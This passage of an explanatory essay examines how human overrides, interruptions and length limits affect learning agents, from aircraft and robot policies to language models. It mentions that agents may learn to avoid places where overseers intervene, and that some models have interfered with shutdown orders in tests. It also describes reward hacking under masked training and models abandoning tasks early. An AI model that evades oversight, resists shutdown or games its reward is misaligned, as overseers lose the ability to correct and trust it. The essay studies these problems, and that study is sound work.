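The supervisor's behaviour mattered too. One that deliberately steered away from the destination and towards traffic lost 25% of missions with 10 steps and 30% with 20. One that flew straight ahead, as an aircraft might when its radio link fails, lost 18–20% with 10 steps and 23% with 20. A planner that knew the true positions of all the aircraft and steered towards the destination did the least harm, but even helpful overrides made some flights fail that would otherwise have succeeded.

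### Why clearing the memory does not help

Collisions increased when Conrad and colleagues wiped the network's memory at handback to clear anything wrong the override had left there. A network wiped during one of the 40-step gaps in destination information has to wait about 20 steps on average for the next reading, and in that time the aircraft flies three metres without a destination. Wiping also erases stored information about traffic that has since dropped out of view.

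They also tried to protect the network's memory during the override by freezing the observations at their last value or blanking them out. Neither method reliably helped, probably because the traffic keeps moving and the aircraft keeps turning, so the network regains control with outdated information about the scene, or none.

Robots that handle objects have a related problem when a person undoes a step of their task or does the next one for them. In *RoboRAM*, Wang, Shinde and colleagues (2026) found that existing robot policies with memory mostly continued as if nothing had changed. After such a change, one policy's arm typically stayed within half a centimetre of its original path, even though the object it needed had moved more than half a metre.

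Clearing the robot's memory helped only if the change had returned the scene to its starting state. In one block-moving task, a robot with a cleared memory succeeded every time after a person undid a step and never after a person completed one. In another task, the robot had already poured twice when somebody took the cookies back out of the microwave. With its memory cleared, it restarted the whole task and ran out of time in 48 of 50 attempts.

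RoboRAM instead moves the robot's memory to the point in the task that matches the scene. If somebody has undone a step, it deletes the later entries. If somebody has completed a step, it adds the entries that the robot's model predicts for that step. On a real robot arm, it succeeded 78% of the time after one-step changes, compared with at most 8% for any other method. The robot was in control throughout these tests, so they don't show how well the method handles overrides. But an operator who takes over, finishes a step and hands back control would leave the same mismatch between the robot's memory and the scene.

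Restoring a saved memory can also work. Zhang and colleagues wiped a robot's memory while it was swapping two blocks, and it then succeeded in 6 of 36 attempts. Restoring one small part of the old memory (4,096 bytes) raised this to 20, compared with 26 for an undisturbed robot.

Both repairs suit tasks in which the important facts stay true, such as where a block started. An aircraft's destination also stays the same, but a saved memory of moving traffic is soon out of date, and the traffic never returns to an earlier step. Conrad and colleagues did not try restoring a saved memory.

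### Telling the network about the override

Their remedy leaves the memory running and adds two inputs at every step: the turn the network proposed last time, and a flag that is 1 if a supervisor replaced that turn and 0 otherwise. The inputs don't include who stepped in or why, because a real aircraft may not have that information.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives a theoretical reason why this should matter. One of two boxes contains a prize, and an agent has learned by watching an expert who always knew which one. If the expert opens box 1, the agent can correctly conclude that the prize is there, because the expert knows more than it does. Now the agent has to choose without knowing, and it picks box 1 at random. If it treats its own choice like the expert's, it becomes certain that the prize is in box 1, when the real chance is still one half because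 its own choice gives it no new information about the prize.

After an override, the agent's history contains both its own actions and the supervisor's. A supervisor's sudden left turn may be evidence of an aircraft on the right, but the agent can make full use of that evidence only if it can tell that the turn wasn't its own. Ortega and colleagues compare this distinction to one in the brain, which sends the senses a copy of each movement command so that the body's own movements aren't mistaken for outside events. They mention the hypothesis that this is why people can't tickle themselves.

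*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes an earlier project that did the opposite. When an agent clearly failed at a task, a person could take over its avatar, and the software fed the person's actions to the agent as if they were the agent's own, to keep its internal representation consistent. This keeps the history free of contradictions but hides the fact that a person was acting.

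Conrad and colleagues built three networks that use the new inputs in different ways. All three first process the inputs about the override separately from those about the flight.

- The dual-feature network joins the two results and stores them in one shared memory.
- The dual-memory network gives each its own memory and combines them only when it chooses a turn.
- The gated network uses the override information to scale and shift each feature of the flight information before it enters the memory.

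The standard network trained with the same overrides, so the differences below don't come from practice.

| Test | Standard network | Three new networks |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions after handback, scheduled overrides | 15% | 4–6% |
| Missions lost, scheduled overrides | 23% | 7–14% |
| Missions lost, overrides likelier as traffic gets closer | 47% | 24–38% |
| Missions lost, human operator | 65% | 21–25% |

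The new networks did at least about as well as the standard one on uninterrupted flights. The dual-memory network was the weakest of the three. It lost about 47% of missions when a supervisor stepped in every time traffic came too close, which was hardly better than the standard network. The dual-feature network lost about 24% and the gated network 29%. Conrad and colleagues suspect that the override information reaches the dual-memory network too late, after the memory of the flight has already formed. The dual-feature network is the simplest of the three and among the best, so the override information itself probably matters more than any elaborate way of keeping it separate.

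The human test is encouraging but small. One operator watched 40 flights with each network on a map and stepped in once per flight, either to prevent a collision or to turn the aircraft towards its destination. The gap between 65% and 25% is too large to be explained by chance, but the new networks differ from each other by only a flight or two. Another operator might take over earlier, hold on longer or hand back in worse positions. The simulation is also flat and simple, and Conrad and colleagues say the results still need checking across more training runs.

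### What masked updates remove and what they leave in

The new networks have to practise on interrupted flights, so Conrad and colleagues mask the steps that a supervisor controlled. They first calculate the advantage of every step from the whole flight, as PPO normally does, and then set it to zero wherever a supervisor was in control:

masked advantage = advantage, if the network was in control
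masked advantage = 0, if a supervisor was in control

The order of these two operations matters. An advantage is a weighted sum of all the critic's later prediction errors in the flight. With their settings, an error k steps later is multiplied by (0.99 × 0.95)^k. Suppose a supervisor takes over, and the manoeuvre leads to an unexpected loss ten steps after the network's last free action. The mask stops the loss from counting against the ten turns that the network proposed in the meantime, but the last free action still gets 0.9405¹⁰, or about 54%, of the loss.

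The critic has no mask, so it learns the return to expect from the network's behaviour and the overrides together. If supervisors often take over in some part of the sky and this reduces the reward, the critic learns a lower value for being there.

Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, prove that masking is exactly right for one purpose. They trained simulated walking robots with a recovery controller that takes over whenever the robot leaves a safe region. As in Ma and colleagues' formula, only the robot's own steps contribute to the gradient, which is

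the average of (sum of ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) over the robot's own steps) × (return of the whole run).

Because the return covers the whole run, masking gives an unbiased estimate of how to improve the return *with* takeovers. In their set-up, a robot earns nothing while the controller is active. With γ = 0.99, a state in which a 20-step takeover begins is then worth 82% (0.99²⁰) as much as the state in which it ends, so even a successful takeover lowers the value of whatever led to it.

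That is what Daneshmand and colleagues want, because they mean to keep the controller for good. For a teacher who plans to remove it, they also derive a limit on how far the return with takeovers can differ from the return without:

difference ≤ 2 × (largest reward per step) × β / (1 − γ)²

Here β is the share of time the robot would spend outside the safe region on its own, with early steps counting more. With γ = 0.99, the formula is useful only if β is below 1%. The experimental results were better than the theory suggested. When the controller was switched off after training, two of the three robots did about as well as before, while the third did worse.

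Masking also has a drawback, because the policy learns nothing directly from the forced steps. On one robot, masking alone gave the lowest reward of any version tested. Among other additions, the full method trains the policy to imitate the controller's actions, but only from takeovers that ended well.

### Informing an agent without teaching it to avoid people

Orseau and Armstrong wanted an interruption to look to the agent like its own choice. The standard network in the aircraft study comes close to this because it is given the turns but not who made them. It performed worst after handback. Giving the network information about overrides made it much safer, but also enables it to learn when overrides tend to happen.

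The flag shows only what has already happened, so it can't indicate when the next override will come. But a network with a memory can link the flag to the events before it. If operators usually step in near a certain landing site, the network could learn to predict this and fly around the site, even if the site is safe and the operators are just nervous.

Whether the agent has a reason to avoid the site where overrides happen depends on its value estimates. The unmasked critic gives it that reason, while the flag makes overrides easier to predict. A network without the flag would also learn to avoid the site if overrides reduced reward, though perhaps more slowly. An agent can also have full information about interruptions and still be indifferent to them. For example, a Q-learning agent that observes its stop button can be indifferent to interruptions because its update leaves them out.

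The aircraft study can't show how serious this is, because the overrides in training came at random times. Supervisors who reacted to traffic appeared only in the tests, after the networks had stopped learning. Each training flight also had at most one override, so a network with the flag could learn to act as if a second would never follow.

Riedl and Harrison avoid the tension by switching the agent to a simulation, which hides the interruption from it. They argue that the jump back to the real world doesn't matter to a trained agent, because it needs only its current state to choose well. This is true in their grid worlds, where the agent sees its whole state. But an agent that flies an aircraft and relies on past observations would return with two seconds of simulated traffic in its memory.

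Combining the flag with the repair suggested for the warehouse robot's wet trips may be more promising. That repair treats the run as cut short at the takeover and uses the critic to estimate the reward from the rest of it. Handback would then start a new run, with the memory and the flag carried over. The network could still learn to recover after an override, because the steps after handback would count in full, but the override would no longer count against its earlier choices. Nobody seems to have tested this combination.

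It would also need good records. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, recommends storing the proposed and executed actions separately, along with what triggered the takeover, and marking which stretches were autonomous, which were under human control and which came after handback. If a log contains only the executed actions, nobody can reconstruct what the network proposed, and the flights can't be used to train a network that needs the proposed actions.

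## Language models that are cut off or expect to be

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it can look back over the text so far, so an interruption can't distort its memory the way an override distorted the aircraft's hidden state. But the model can only take in a limited amount of text, called its context window. The instructions, any documents the model has opened and everything it has written count towards this limit.

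A model may hurry or give up because it anticipates, rightly or wrongly, that it will run out of room. It may also cope badly with an interruption it had no reason to expect. If its trainers cut off long answers during reinforcement learning, it may keep writing short ones after the limit is removed.

### Expecting to run out of room

When Cognition rebuilt its coding agent, Devin, around Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it found that the model began to summarise its progress and hurry to finish as it approached the end of its context window (*Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5*, 2025). Sometimes the model took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete with plenty of room left, because it consistently underestimated how many tokens remained. Cognition called this "context anxiety".

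Telling the model at the start of the prompt not to wrap up early wasn't enough, so the engineers repeated the reminder at the end. They also enabled a version with a million-token context window but capped its use at 200,000 tokens, and the model stopped rushing. This suggests that the model was reacting to how much room it appeared to have left, rather than how much text was already in the window. The evidence is one developer's account of one product, and it gives no figures for how often the problem occurred.

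Some software now reports the remaining space in the context window to the model after every tool call, a feature that *LOCA-bench* (2026) calls context awareness. This report serves the same purpose as the clock in a timed task, and the agent stops too soon if either one understates how much is left.

In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) gave six language models 270 Tower of Hanoi puzzles each, with 2 to 12 disks. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so the researchers knew how long a complete answer had to be. They had other language models search the six models' reasoning for complaints that the answer would be too long to write out.

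Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave up with such a complaint in 73% of its failures and DeepSeek R1 in 66%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in only 11% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that had troubled Cognition, was therefore among the least affected. Both findings can be right, because writing out a list of moves is very different from working on a codebase for hours.

Among attempts by the same model at the same number of disks, accuracy was about 15 percentage points lower when the reasoning contained a complaint. Correct answers were 54% longer than incorrect ones. Models that complained overestimated the length of their answers by about 24%, while the others underestimated it by 19%. Igbinedion and colleagues conclude that overestimating the work leads models to abandon it.

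That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The researchers asked for the estimates after the model had written its answer, so they measured how well it could count finished text, not its earlier expectations. A model that has become confused by the puzzle may also be more likely to complain about length. In a second task, finding the shortest path through a grid, complaints again went with lower accuracy, but correct answers were shorter instead of longer. The model also overestimated the length of the task, whereas Cognition described a model underestimating the room it had left, although both mistakes can make a model stop early.

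Some of the complaints were also justified. The largest puzzle takes 4,095 moves. The researchers estimated that the Claude models use 25 tokens per move, so a full answer needs about 102,000 tokens, which is more than those models' limit of 64,000. The ten-disk puzzle needs only about 26,000, so a complaint there is better evidence of a mistake.

As a remedy, Igbinedion and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, on reasoning that had led to correct answers and contained no complaints. They used puzzles with even numbers of disks and tested the model on odd numbers. The rate of complaints fell from 28% to 12% with five disks and from 63% to 34% with seven. Accuracy improved much less. The model solved 25 of 30 five-disk puzzles instead of 23, and two seven-disk puzzles instead of one.

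Leaving out the complaints helped on the five-disk puzzles, since a version trained on all the correct reasoning, complaints included, solved only 14 of them. On small grids, which neither version had practised, the version trained without complaints solved 9 of 30 and the version trained with them solved 7, compared with 1 before training. Most of that improvement therefore came from practice on correct reasoning in general. The experiment shows that trainers can reduce the habit, but it doesn't show how the models acquired it.

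Some models from late 2026 summarize their history long before they run out of room. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 on two kinds of long task, letting each model replace part of its history with a summary whenever it chose. When told to wait until 85% of their token budget was full, the models generally did, although Opus 5.5 hardly ever used the tool at all. Without that instruction, Kimi K3 typically made its first summary when 29% of a 128,000-token budget was full, and Opus 5.5 at 16%. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so at 40% of a 256,000-token budget. The instruction made less difference to GPT-6.1 Sol.

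Devoto and colleagues call this context anxiety too, but a model that summarises early hasn't abandoned its task. At budgets of 128,000 tokens and above, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 8 points lower than when the software decided when to summarise. The other two models had no comparable drop.

Opus 5.5's behavior was closer to what Cognition had seen. When it had a budget of 64,000 tokens and was warned that space was running low, it usually returned an answer, while the other models mostly wrote a summary and continued. Here the warning was accurate, so the model hadn't misjudged how much space it had left, but it finished early even though it had a tool for making more space.

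Kimi K3's developers penalised overly long runs during training, and Devoto and colleagues suggest that this taught the model to save tokens even when it has plenty, though they didn't test the idea. The behaviour is clearly anticipation, because it starts well before the limit, but nobody has traced it to particular interruptions in training.

### Interrupting a model while it reasons

Reasoning models write out their working, often at great length, before they answer. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, tested what happens when someone interrupts that reasoning. They first let a model finish its reasoning, then cut it off at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length, inserted a message, and let the model continue from there.

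The main tests used three open models, Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2, which have 8 to 24 billion parameters. The mathematics problems ranged from school arithmetic (GSM8K) through harder problems (MATH-500) to the American competition AIME. The tests also included programming tasks from LiveCodeBench.

In the harshest version, the inserted message ended the reasoning and required an answer. Accuracy was usually higher the later this happened. But on AIME and the programming tasks, a model that had to stop early often continued reasoning inside its answer, which could then be ten times its normal length. Wu and colleagues call this reasoning leakage. One program contained dozens of comments in which the model kept reconsidering which roads in a network were critical.

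Leakage of reasoning into the answer matters most when someone needs the answer quickly. It probably improves accuracy, because making the models start with the final result shortened their answers to maths problems but also made them less accurate. This approach hardly worked for programming, where a model can still put its reasoning in the comments.

A milder message asked the model to hurry but allowed it to keep reasoning. This did little harm on easy problems, but on hard ones Qwen3 and GPT-OSS sometimes stopped reasoning almost at once and gave a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by up to 30%. Wu and colleagues call this "panic" and define it as ending the reasoning after using less than 1% of the remaining context. In one example, GPT-OSS had worked out that 115 of 210 lottery draws would win a prize. After being told to hurry, it wrote the right fractions, 1/210 and 115/210, but divided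 them incorrectly and got 1/105 instead of 1/115.

Panic was the main cause of new errors when the request came 30% of the way through. It accounted for over 90% of them according to the paper's summary of its results, though the main text attributes "up to 80%" of the lost performance to it. GPT-OSS-20B panicked on about 31% of AIME attempts at that point, but on under 5% when the request came at 90%, because by then it had usually done most of the work.

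The third kind of message changed the problem. The researchers altered each problem's details beforehand, then sent a correction partway through. For example, a model might start looking for the smallest perimeter of a triangle with two sides of 10, then be told that the sides are 8 and that it should find the largest perimeter. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the update came late. When the update came at the 30% mark, the model had questioned it or gone back to the version it was given first in about 80% of the errors. Wu and colleagues call this self-doubt. It was more common in mathematics than in programming, and rare in GPT-OSS.

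The doubt is somewhat reasonable, because the correction appeared in the middle of the model's own reasoning, where a user's words don't normally appear, and it contradicted the problem statement. A warning in the system prompt that updates might come didn't prevent the errors.

Adding a sentence after the update helped much more. Written in the model's own voice, it said that the model had verified that the update came from the user. The researchers call this prompt guidance. It removed the problem on GSM8K and MATH-500 and reduced it on AIME and the programming tasks, though Qwen3 remained fragile in programming. A reworded version worked about equally well. The sentence resembles the flag that improved the aircraft's flying after an override, because both indicate that something came from outside. But the language model still has the original task in its context and has to work out which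 parts of its reasoning no longer apply.

Doubt can also be useful. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports experiments that altered models' reasoning, sometimes by inserting errors. Expressions of doubt rose sharply just after the change and returned to their usual rate within about five sentences. Larger models reacted more consistently. A model should question an inserted error, so training it to accept whatever appears in its reasoning would be a poor way to reduce self-doubt. Models need some way to tell a user's correction from a mistake.

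### Larger models and longer tasks

Wu and colleagues relied on small open models because companies don't let outsiders edit the hidden reasoning of their best ones. Size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. GPT-OSS-120B leaked less reasoning than its smaller relative but panicked more often, in 53% of attempts compared with 31%. The researchers also tested GPT-5.4-Mini with its hidden reasoning switched off and its reasoning written in the answer instead. All three failures appeared, but the model reasons much worse in that mode, so the result is weak evidence of how it normally behaves.

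Newer tests cover agents that users interrupt during longer jobs. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave six models 165 tasks on working copies of websites, such as an online shop and a map. About 60% of the way through a task, the user added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a condition. After an added requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 55% of the tasks and Mistral Large 3 about 23%. Most successes came within ten actions of the user's message.

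The comparison runs in this study never received the user's message, so they can't show how much harm the interruption did. They do show that agents can use new information. Opus 4.5 succeeded on 70 tasks where the comparison run had failed, and failed on only one where the comparison run had succeeded.

The failures involve the state of the website as well as the text. An agent can understand an interruption but still fail to undo what it did before. In one task, an agent was comparing travel times to a university when the user changed the starting point. In the failed run, the agent acknowledged the change but left the old starting point in the form, so it reported times for the wrong journey. In the successful run, it corrected the form and recalculated the route.

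Voice assistants also have to keep track of how much the user has heard. *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026) tested five of them as they reported the results of a task. On average, they resumed an unfinished report 74% of the time after a pause but only 49% of the time after a question from the user, even though their instructions required them to resume. This is difficult partly because the assistant may have sent audio that the user's device hasn't played yet. If it treats everything it has sent as heard, it skips information when it resumes. The best assistant, GPT Live 1.0, left out information in 7% of cases after a question, and the worst, Realtime 2, in 80%.

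*EchoChain* (2026) describes similar lapses in conversation. An assistant may answer the interruption and drop the original request, or follow a formatting rule after one interruption and forget it after the next. It may also acknowledge that the user avoids caffeine and then recommend a drink that contains it.

All of these are failures to recover from an interruption. The tests measure what a model does afterwards, so they provide no evidence that it had changed its earlier behaviour to avoid or prepare for one. Some language models have also interfered with shutdown orders in tests, but training that rewards finishing the task could produce this even in a model that was never interrupted during training.

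### How a length limit enters the score

Training can teach a model to anticipate a limit, and here the evidence is much clearer. To train a reasoning model, developers commonly have it write several answers to the same question. A program checks the final results and gives, say, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In GRPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, the advantage, which sets how far the update favours or discourages an answer, is

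(its score − the group's average score) / the group's standard deviation.

Developers also set a maximum length, because long answers are slow and expensive to generate. An answer that reaches the limit has no final result to check, so by default it scores 0, as though it had failed, however good its reasoning was. The usual remedy is to have a critic estimate what would have followed, but GRPO has no critic.

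The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) shows why this favours short answers. For any question, the average score is

p × r,

where p is the share of answers that finish within the limit and r is the accuracy of those answers. Suppose 60% finish and half of these are correct, for an average of 0.30. If the model writes more briefly, so that 90% finish but only 40% of them are correct, the average rises to 0.36. The update therefore favours the change, although the finished answers have got worse.

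In Skywork's training, a limit of 8,000 tokens cut off about 40% of answers at first. During the first 100 steps, the overall score rose mainly because more answers finished within the limit. The accuracy of finished answers fell sharply over those steps and began to recover only later. *PAEC* (2026) reports a milder form of the same adaptation, in which about a tenth of answers were too long at the start and fewer were too long as training went on.

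If every good answer to a question is longer than the limit, the whole group scores 0, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The harm is greater when only some good answers are too long, because the model then learns to prefer short answers and may also do so on problems that need more work.

Skywork then tested the model with a limit of 32,000 tokens. The model's answers averaged 5,400 tokens, down from 12,500 before training. Like the warehouse robot staying indoors, this is learned anticipation, because the model kept avoiding a limit that no longer applied. It can do this without any information that a limit exists.

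The shorter answers did no lasting damage in this case. Accuracy on AIME stayed about the same, and when the developers raised the limit in later stages, answers grew longer again and accuracy improved. Some developers want models to be concise. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) therefore gives a score of 1 to correct answers within a chosen length and 0 to everything else.

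### Masking and softer penalties

A trainer who doesn't want to teach brevity can mask cut-off answers, so that the update neither encourages nor discourages them. The effect of masking depends on whether those answers still count towards the group's average.

A group of four answers might include one that is short and correct, one that is short and wrong, and two that were on their way to a correct result when they hit the limit.

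| Answer | Score | Advantage without masking | Masked, but still in the average | Masked and left out of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 1 | +1.73 | +1.73 | +1 |
| Short and wrong | 0 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −1 |
| Each answer cut off | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | 0 |

Without masking, the two cut-off responses are penalized as much as a wrong answer, even though their reasoning is sound. If the trainer masks them but keeps them in the average, the two finished answers have a combined advantage of +1.15, so the update still favours finishing somewhat. If the trainer also leaves them out of the average, the advantages of the finished answers cancel, and the update no longer favours finishing.

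Skywork tried all three approaches. When the developers left the cut-off answers out of the average, the accuracy of finished answers rose, but more and more answers ran over the limit and the overall score fell. They regarded this as a form of reward hacking. Keeping the answers in the average gave results between those of full masking and no masking. With a limit of 32,000 tokens at test time, all three versions were about equally accurate, so the developers chose no masking, which also gave shorter answers.

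In *EasyPPO*, Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in PPO, where a critic supplies the average. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on programming problems, with answers limited to about 33,000 tokens. When they removed cut-off answers from the training of both the policy and the critic, almost every answer eventually hit the limit, while the few that finished scored better and better. They proved that, with an accurate critic, this kind of training maximises only the score of finished answers, so a model can do well on that measure while hardly ever finishing. Deleting the interrupted runs at the loading dock made the short cut look good for the same reason.

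Zhou and colleagues got better results by masking the policy's update for cut-off answers while letting the critic learn from every answer. This didn't make training fully stable, and they had to adjust the critic's training in other ways too. Conrad and colleagues used the same approach with their aircraft, at the risk of teaching it to avoid places where people intervene. For a language model with a real length limit, though, learning to avoid the interruption is useful.

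Another option is to make the penalty gradual, so that an answer starts losing points before it reaches the cut-off. In *DAPO* (2025), researchers from ByteDance and Tsinghua University applied no length penalty up to 16,384 tokens, then one that grew steadily to a full point at 20,480, where they cut the answer off. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens, halfway between the two, loses half a point.

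When the researchers added their changes one at a time, masking raised the score on AIME 2024 from 30 to 36, and the gradual penalty later raised it from 38 to 41. These gains may depend on the order of the changes. Neither method helped in the experiments reported in *VL Norm* (2025). Masking produced the longest answers there, while the gradual penalty made answers so short that the model explored less.

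The tightness of the limit may explain part of the disagreement. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found that masking helped under a limit of 8,000 tokens, helped less at 16,000, and made almost no difference at 24,000. At 32,000, training without masking gave better results. A tight limit cuts off a lot of good reasoning, so a zero score is often undeserved, while an answer that is still unfinished at a generous limit is more likely to be unproductive. But tightness can't explain all of the disagreement, because Skywork saw no benefit from masking even at 8,000 tokens.

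A trainer can also try to separate good unfinished answers from bad ones. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), which studied models that write code, masked only some of the answers that reached the limit and did not mask repetitive ones. Training was more stable and the final results were better than with full masking or no masking. With full masking, results improved quickly at first and then declined.

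Simply raising the limit can encourage padding. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), a limit of 32,000 tokens led to answers nearly twice as long as those under a limit of 16,000, for very little extra reward. Answers grew longer during training even on questions that the model already got right at the first attempt. Some pressure towards brevity is therefore useful, and Skywork's staged approach is a reasonable way to apply it. The approach starts with a tight limit to remove padding, then raises it so that the model can learn to solve problems that need longer answers.

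## Testing whether interruptions have changed what was learned

Skywork's developers learned how a length limit had changed their model by testing it with a higher limit. The same test works for other agents, but it requires a second agent for comparison, because a poor score without interruptions might just mean the task is hard.

The teacher trains one agent with interruptions and one without, and keeps everything else the same. Both agents then do the task with interruptions switched off and again with them switched on. Learning stays off during the tests so neither agent can adapt to them.

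The numbers below are invented. They describe three warehouse robots on trips to the yard, where a person sometimes takes over and then hands back control, so an interrupted trip can still succeed.

| Robot | Success, interruptions off | Success, interruptions on | Trips interrupted when on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, trained without interruptions | 90% | 70% | 40% |
| B, trained with interruptions | 88% | 80% | 40% |
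| C, trained with interruptions | 55% | 54% | 2% |

With interruptions off, B is only 2 points behind A, which suggests that the interruptions did little harm to what B learned. C is 35 points behind, more likely because it avoids the yard than because it is just clumsy. If clumsiness were the reason, people would have to help C at least as often as they help A.

With interruptions switched on, A loses 20 points because it has never practised recovering from one. B loses only 8, and C loses 1. C loses so little because it rarely does anything that leads to an interruption, so the small drop alone doesn't show that C is the most robust of the three.

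The two robots also need equal practice at driving themselves. If people controlled a quarter of B's training steps, the teacher should stop A's training once A has driven itself for as many steps as B did. If training without interruptions would be dangerous, A has to learn in a simulator. B should then learn there too, or the comparison will mix the effect of interruptions with the effect of the simulator.

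### Scoring the task separately from the reward

The tester needs a measure of success that the agent wasn't trained on. Leike and colleagues gave each of their grid worlds a performance function, a second score that reflects what the designers want and that the agent never observes. In Off-Switch, performance equals the reward on uninterrupted runs. Pressing the button earned more reward in the earlier calculation, but the agent that leaves the button alone has the higher performance score, 40 to 36.

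A gap of 4 points is easy to miss on a graph, so the tester should also record directly whether the agent pressed the button. Leike and colleagues call their measure an imperfect approximation. It can fail if the agent knows in advance whether an interruption is coming, because the agent could then leave the button alone only on runs with no interruption, where doing so doesn't reduce its reward.

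For the warehouse robot, a suitable score is the number of boxes that reach the shelves. Scoring the task itself matters most with methods such as RLIF, whose training reward measures only the absence of interruptions, so a robot that never moves gets the maximum reward. The agent also shouldn't decide when it has finished. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) describes a robot-hand project that measured the error when the controller predicted it had reached its goal, which let the policy determine when its own performance was measured.

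The tester should also assign the jobs. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, give an example in which a robot succeeds at four kinds of job 98%, 95%, 86% and 94% of the time. When the share of the hardest kind rises from 5% to 20%, mostly replacing the easiest, overall success falls from 96.2% to about 94.3%, although the robot hasn't changed. Conversely, an agent that avoids difficult jobs would raise its average without becoming more skilled.

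### Why fewer interruptions can be a bad sign

Teachers hope to see the interruption rate fall, but it also fell for the hovering lander. The rate can even fall without any change in the agent, because the supervisor has become more patient or less attentive, or because somebody has changed the settings of an automatic monitor. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the interruption rate together with the success rate and the specification of the detector that triggers the interruptions.

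Takeovers may also become rarer because each one lasts longer. *AURA* (2026), on shared control of robots in cities, compares takeovers of different assumed lengths in 29 scenarios. Longer takeovers covered moments that would otherwise have triggered new ones, so there were fewer takeovers but more time under human control. A tester should therefore record both the number of takeovers and their total duration.

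California has stopped using a measure of this kind. Companies testing self-driving cars there used to report every disengagement, meaning every time the autonomous mode was deactivated. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles dropped these reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights" (*Final Statement of Reasons*, 2026). They mixed real failures with precautionary and routine interventions. Companies had lobbied for the change, partly to reduce their paperwork, but the department's objection is sound.

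The replacements are more specific. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), companies must now report total miles, certain hard-braking events, takeovers that follow a system failure, and every time a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it. The department had previously learned of stuck cars only through social media and the news. A car that stops in the road is the closest traffic equivalent of a hovering lander, so it makes sense to count these cases separately.

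Emergency stops leave another gap, because nobody knows how the run would have ended. Yang and colleagues recommend reporting a range. In their example, somebody stopped 12 of 500 runs early, and none of the 500 is known to have failed. The failure rate for the 500 runs is 0% if all 12 would have ended well and 2.4% if none would have. To estimate the failure rate of future runs, a cautious tester can count all 12 as failures, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 3.9% if the runs are independent. Yang and colleagues warn that calling a stop precautionary doesn't show that the run would have been safe.

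### How many runs it takes

Suppose the teacher wants to detect a fall in success from 90% to 80%. The usual standard accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference (the significance level) and asks for an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). The number of runs for each agent is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. For 90% and 80%, this is

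7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 196,

or about 200 runs per agent. Rates nearer the middle need more, because their results vary more. For 60% against 70%, the formula gives 353, close to the 356 in *Physical AI*.

Robot C's fall to 55% is large enough to detect with 22 runs per robot, but detecting a real fall from 90% to 88% for Robot B would take about 3,800. With 200 runs each, the 95% interval for B's difference from A extends from 8 points worse to 4 points better, so finding "no significant difference" would be weak evidence that B performs as well as A. It is better to decide beforehand how large a loss is acceptable. If the limit is 5 points and both robots really succeed 90% of the time, the teacher needs about 565 runs per robot for an 80% chance of ruling out a larger loss.

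Robot studies often use far fewer trials. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives 95% intervals for experiments with ten trials. Nine successes are compatible with a true success rate from 60% to 98%, and eight with 49% to 94%, so ten trials can't show that an agent with nine successes is better than one with eight. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, recommends at least 100 runs per task to detect differences smaller than 10 percentage points. Even that looks low, because with 100 runs per agent, a fall from 90% to 80% would be statistically significant only about half the time.

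These calculations assume independent runs. If a robot does several jobs in a row, a box dropped during one may get in the way of the next three. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of industrial robot tasks, therefore recommends treating the whole run as the unit of analysis, or allowing for the dependence between jobs.

Training also involves luck. Suppose robots trained in the same way differ in their true success rates by a standard deviation of 5 points. Two such robots will typically differ by about 7 points, and more testing won't remove that difference. A teacher who wants to judge a training method rather than one particular robot will learn more from testing ten robots 20 times each than from testing one robot 200 times. Pronovost and colleagues typically trained 5 to 10 agents for each setting.

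The tester needs fewer runs if they are matched, as in the paired aircraft flights. Both robots get the same starting positions, boxes and weather, and only the pairs in which one succeeds and the other fails count as evidence of a difference. If A alone succeeds in 13% of pairs and B alone in 3%, about 125 pairs are enough to detect the 10-point gap. Matching reduces the number of runs only slightly if one robot's failures are unrelated to the other's.

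Matched runs also show what an interruption does to a single agent. Conrad and colleagues' measure of lost missions leaves out pairs in which an override rescues a flight that would have failed. A tester should also count those pairs and subtract them from the lost missions to get the net harm.

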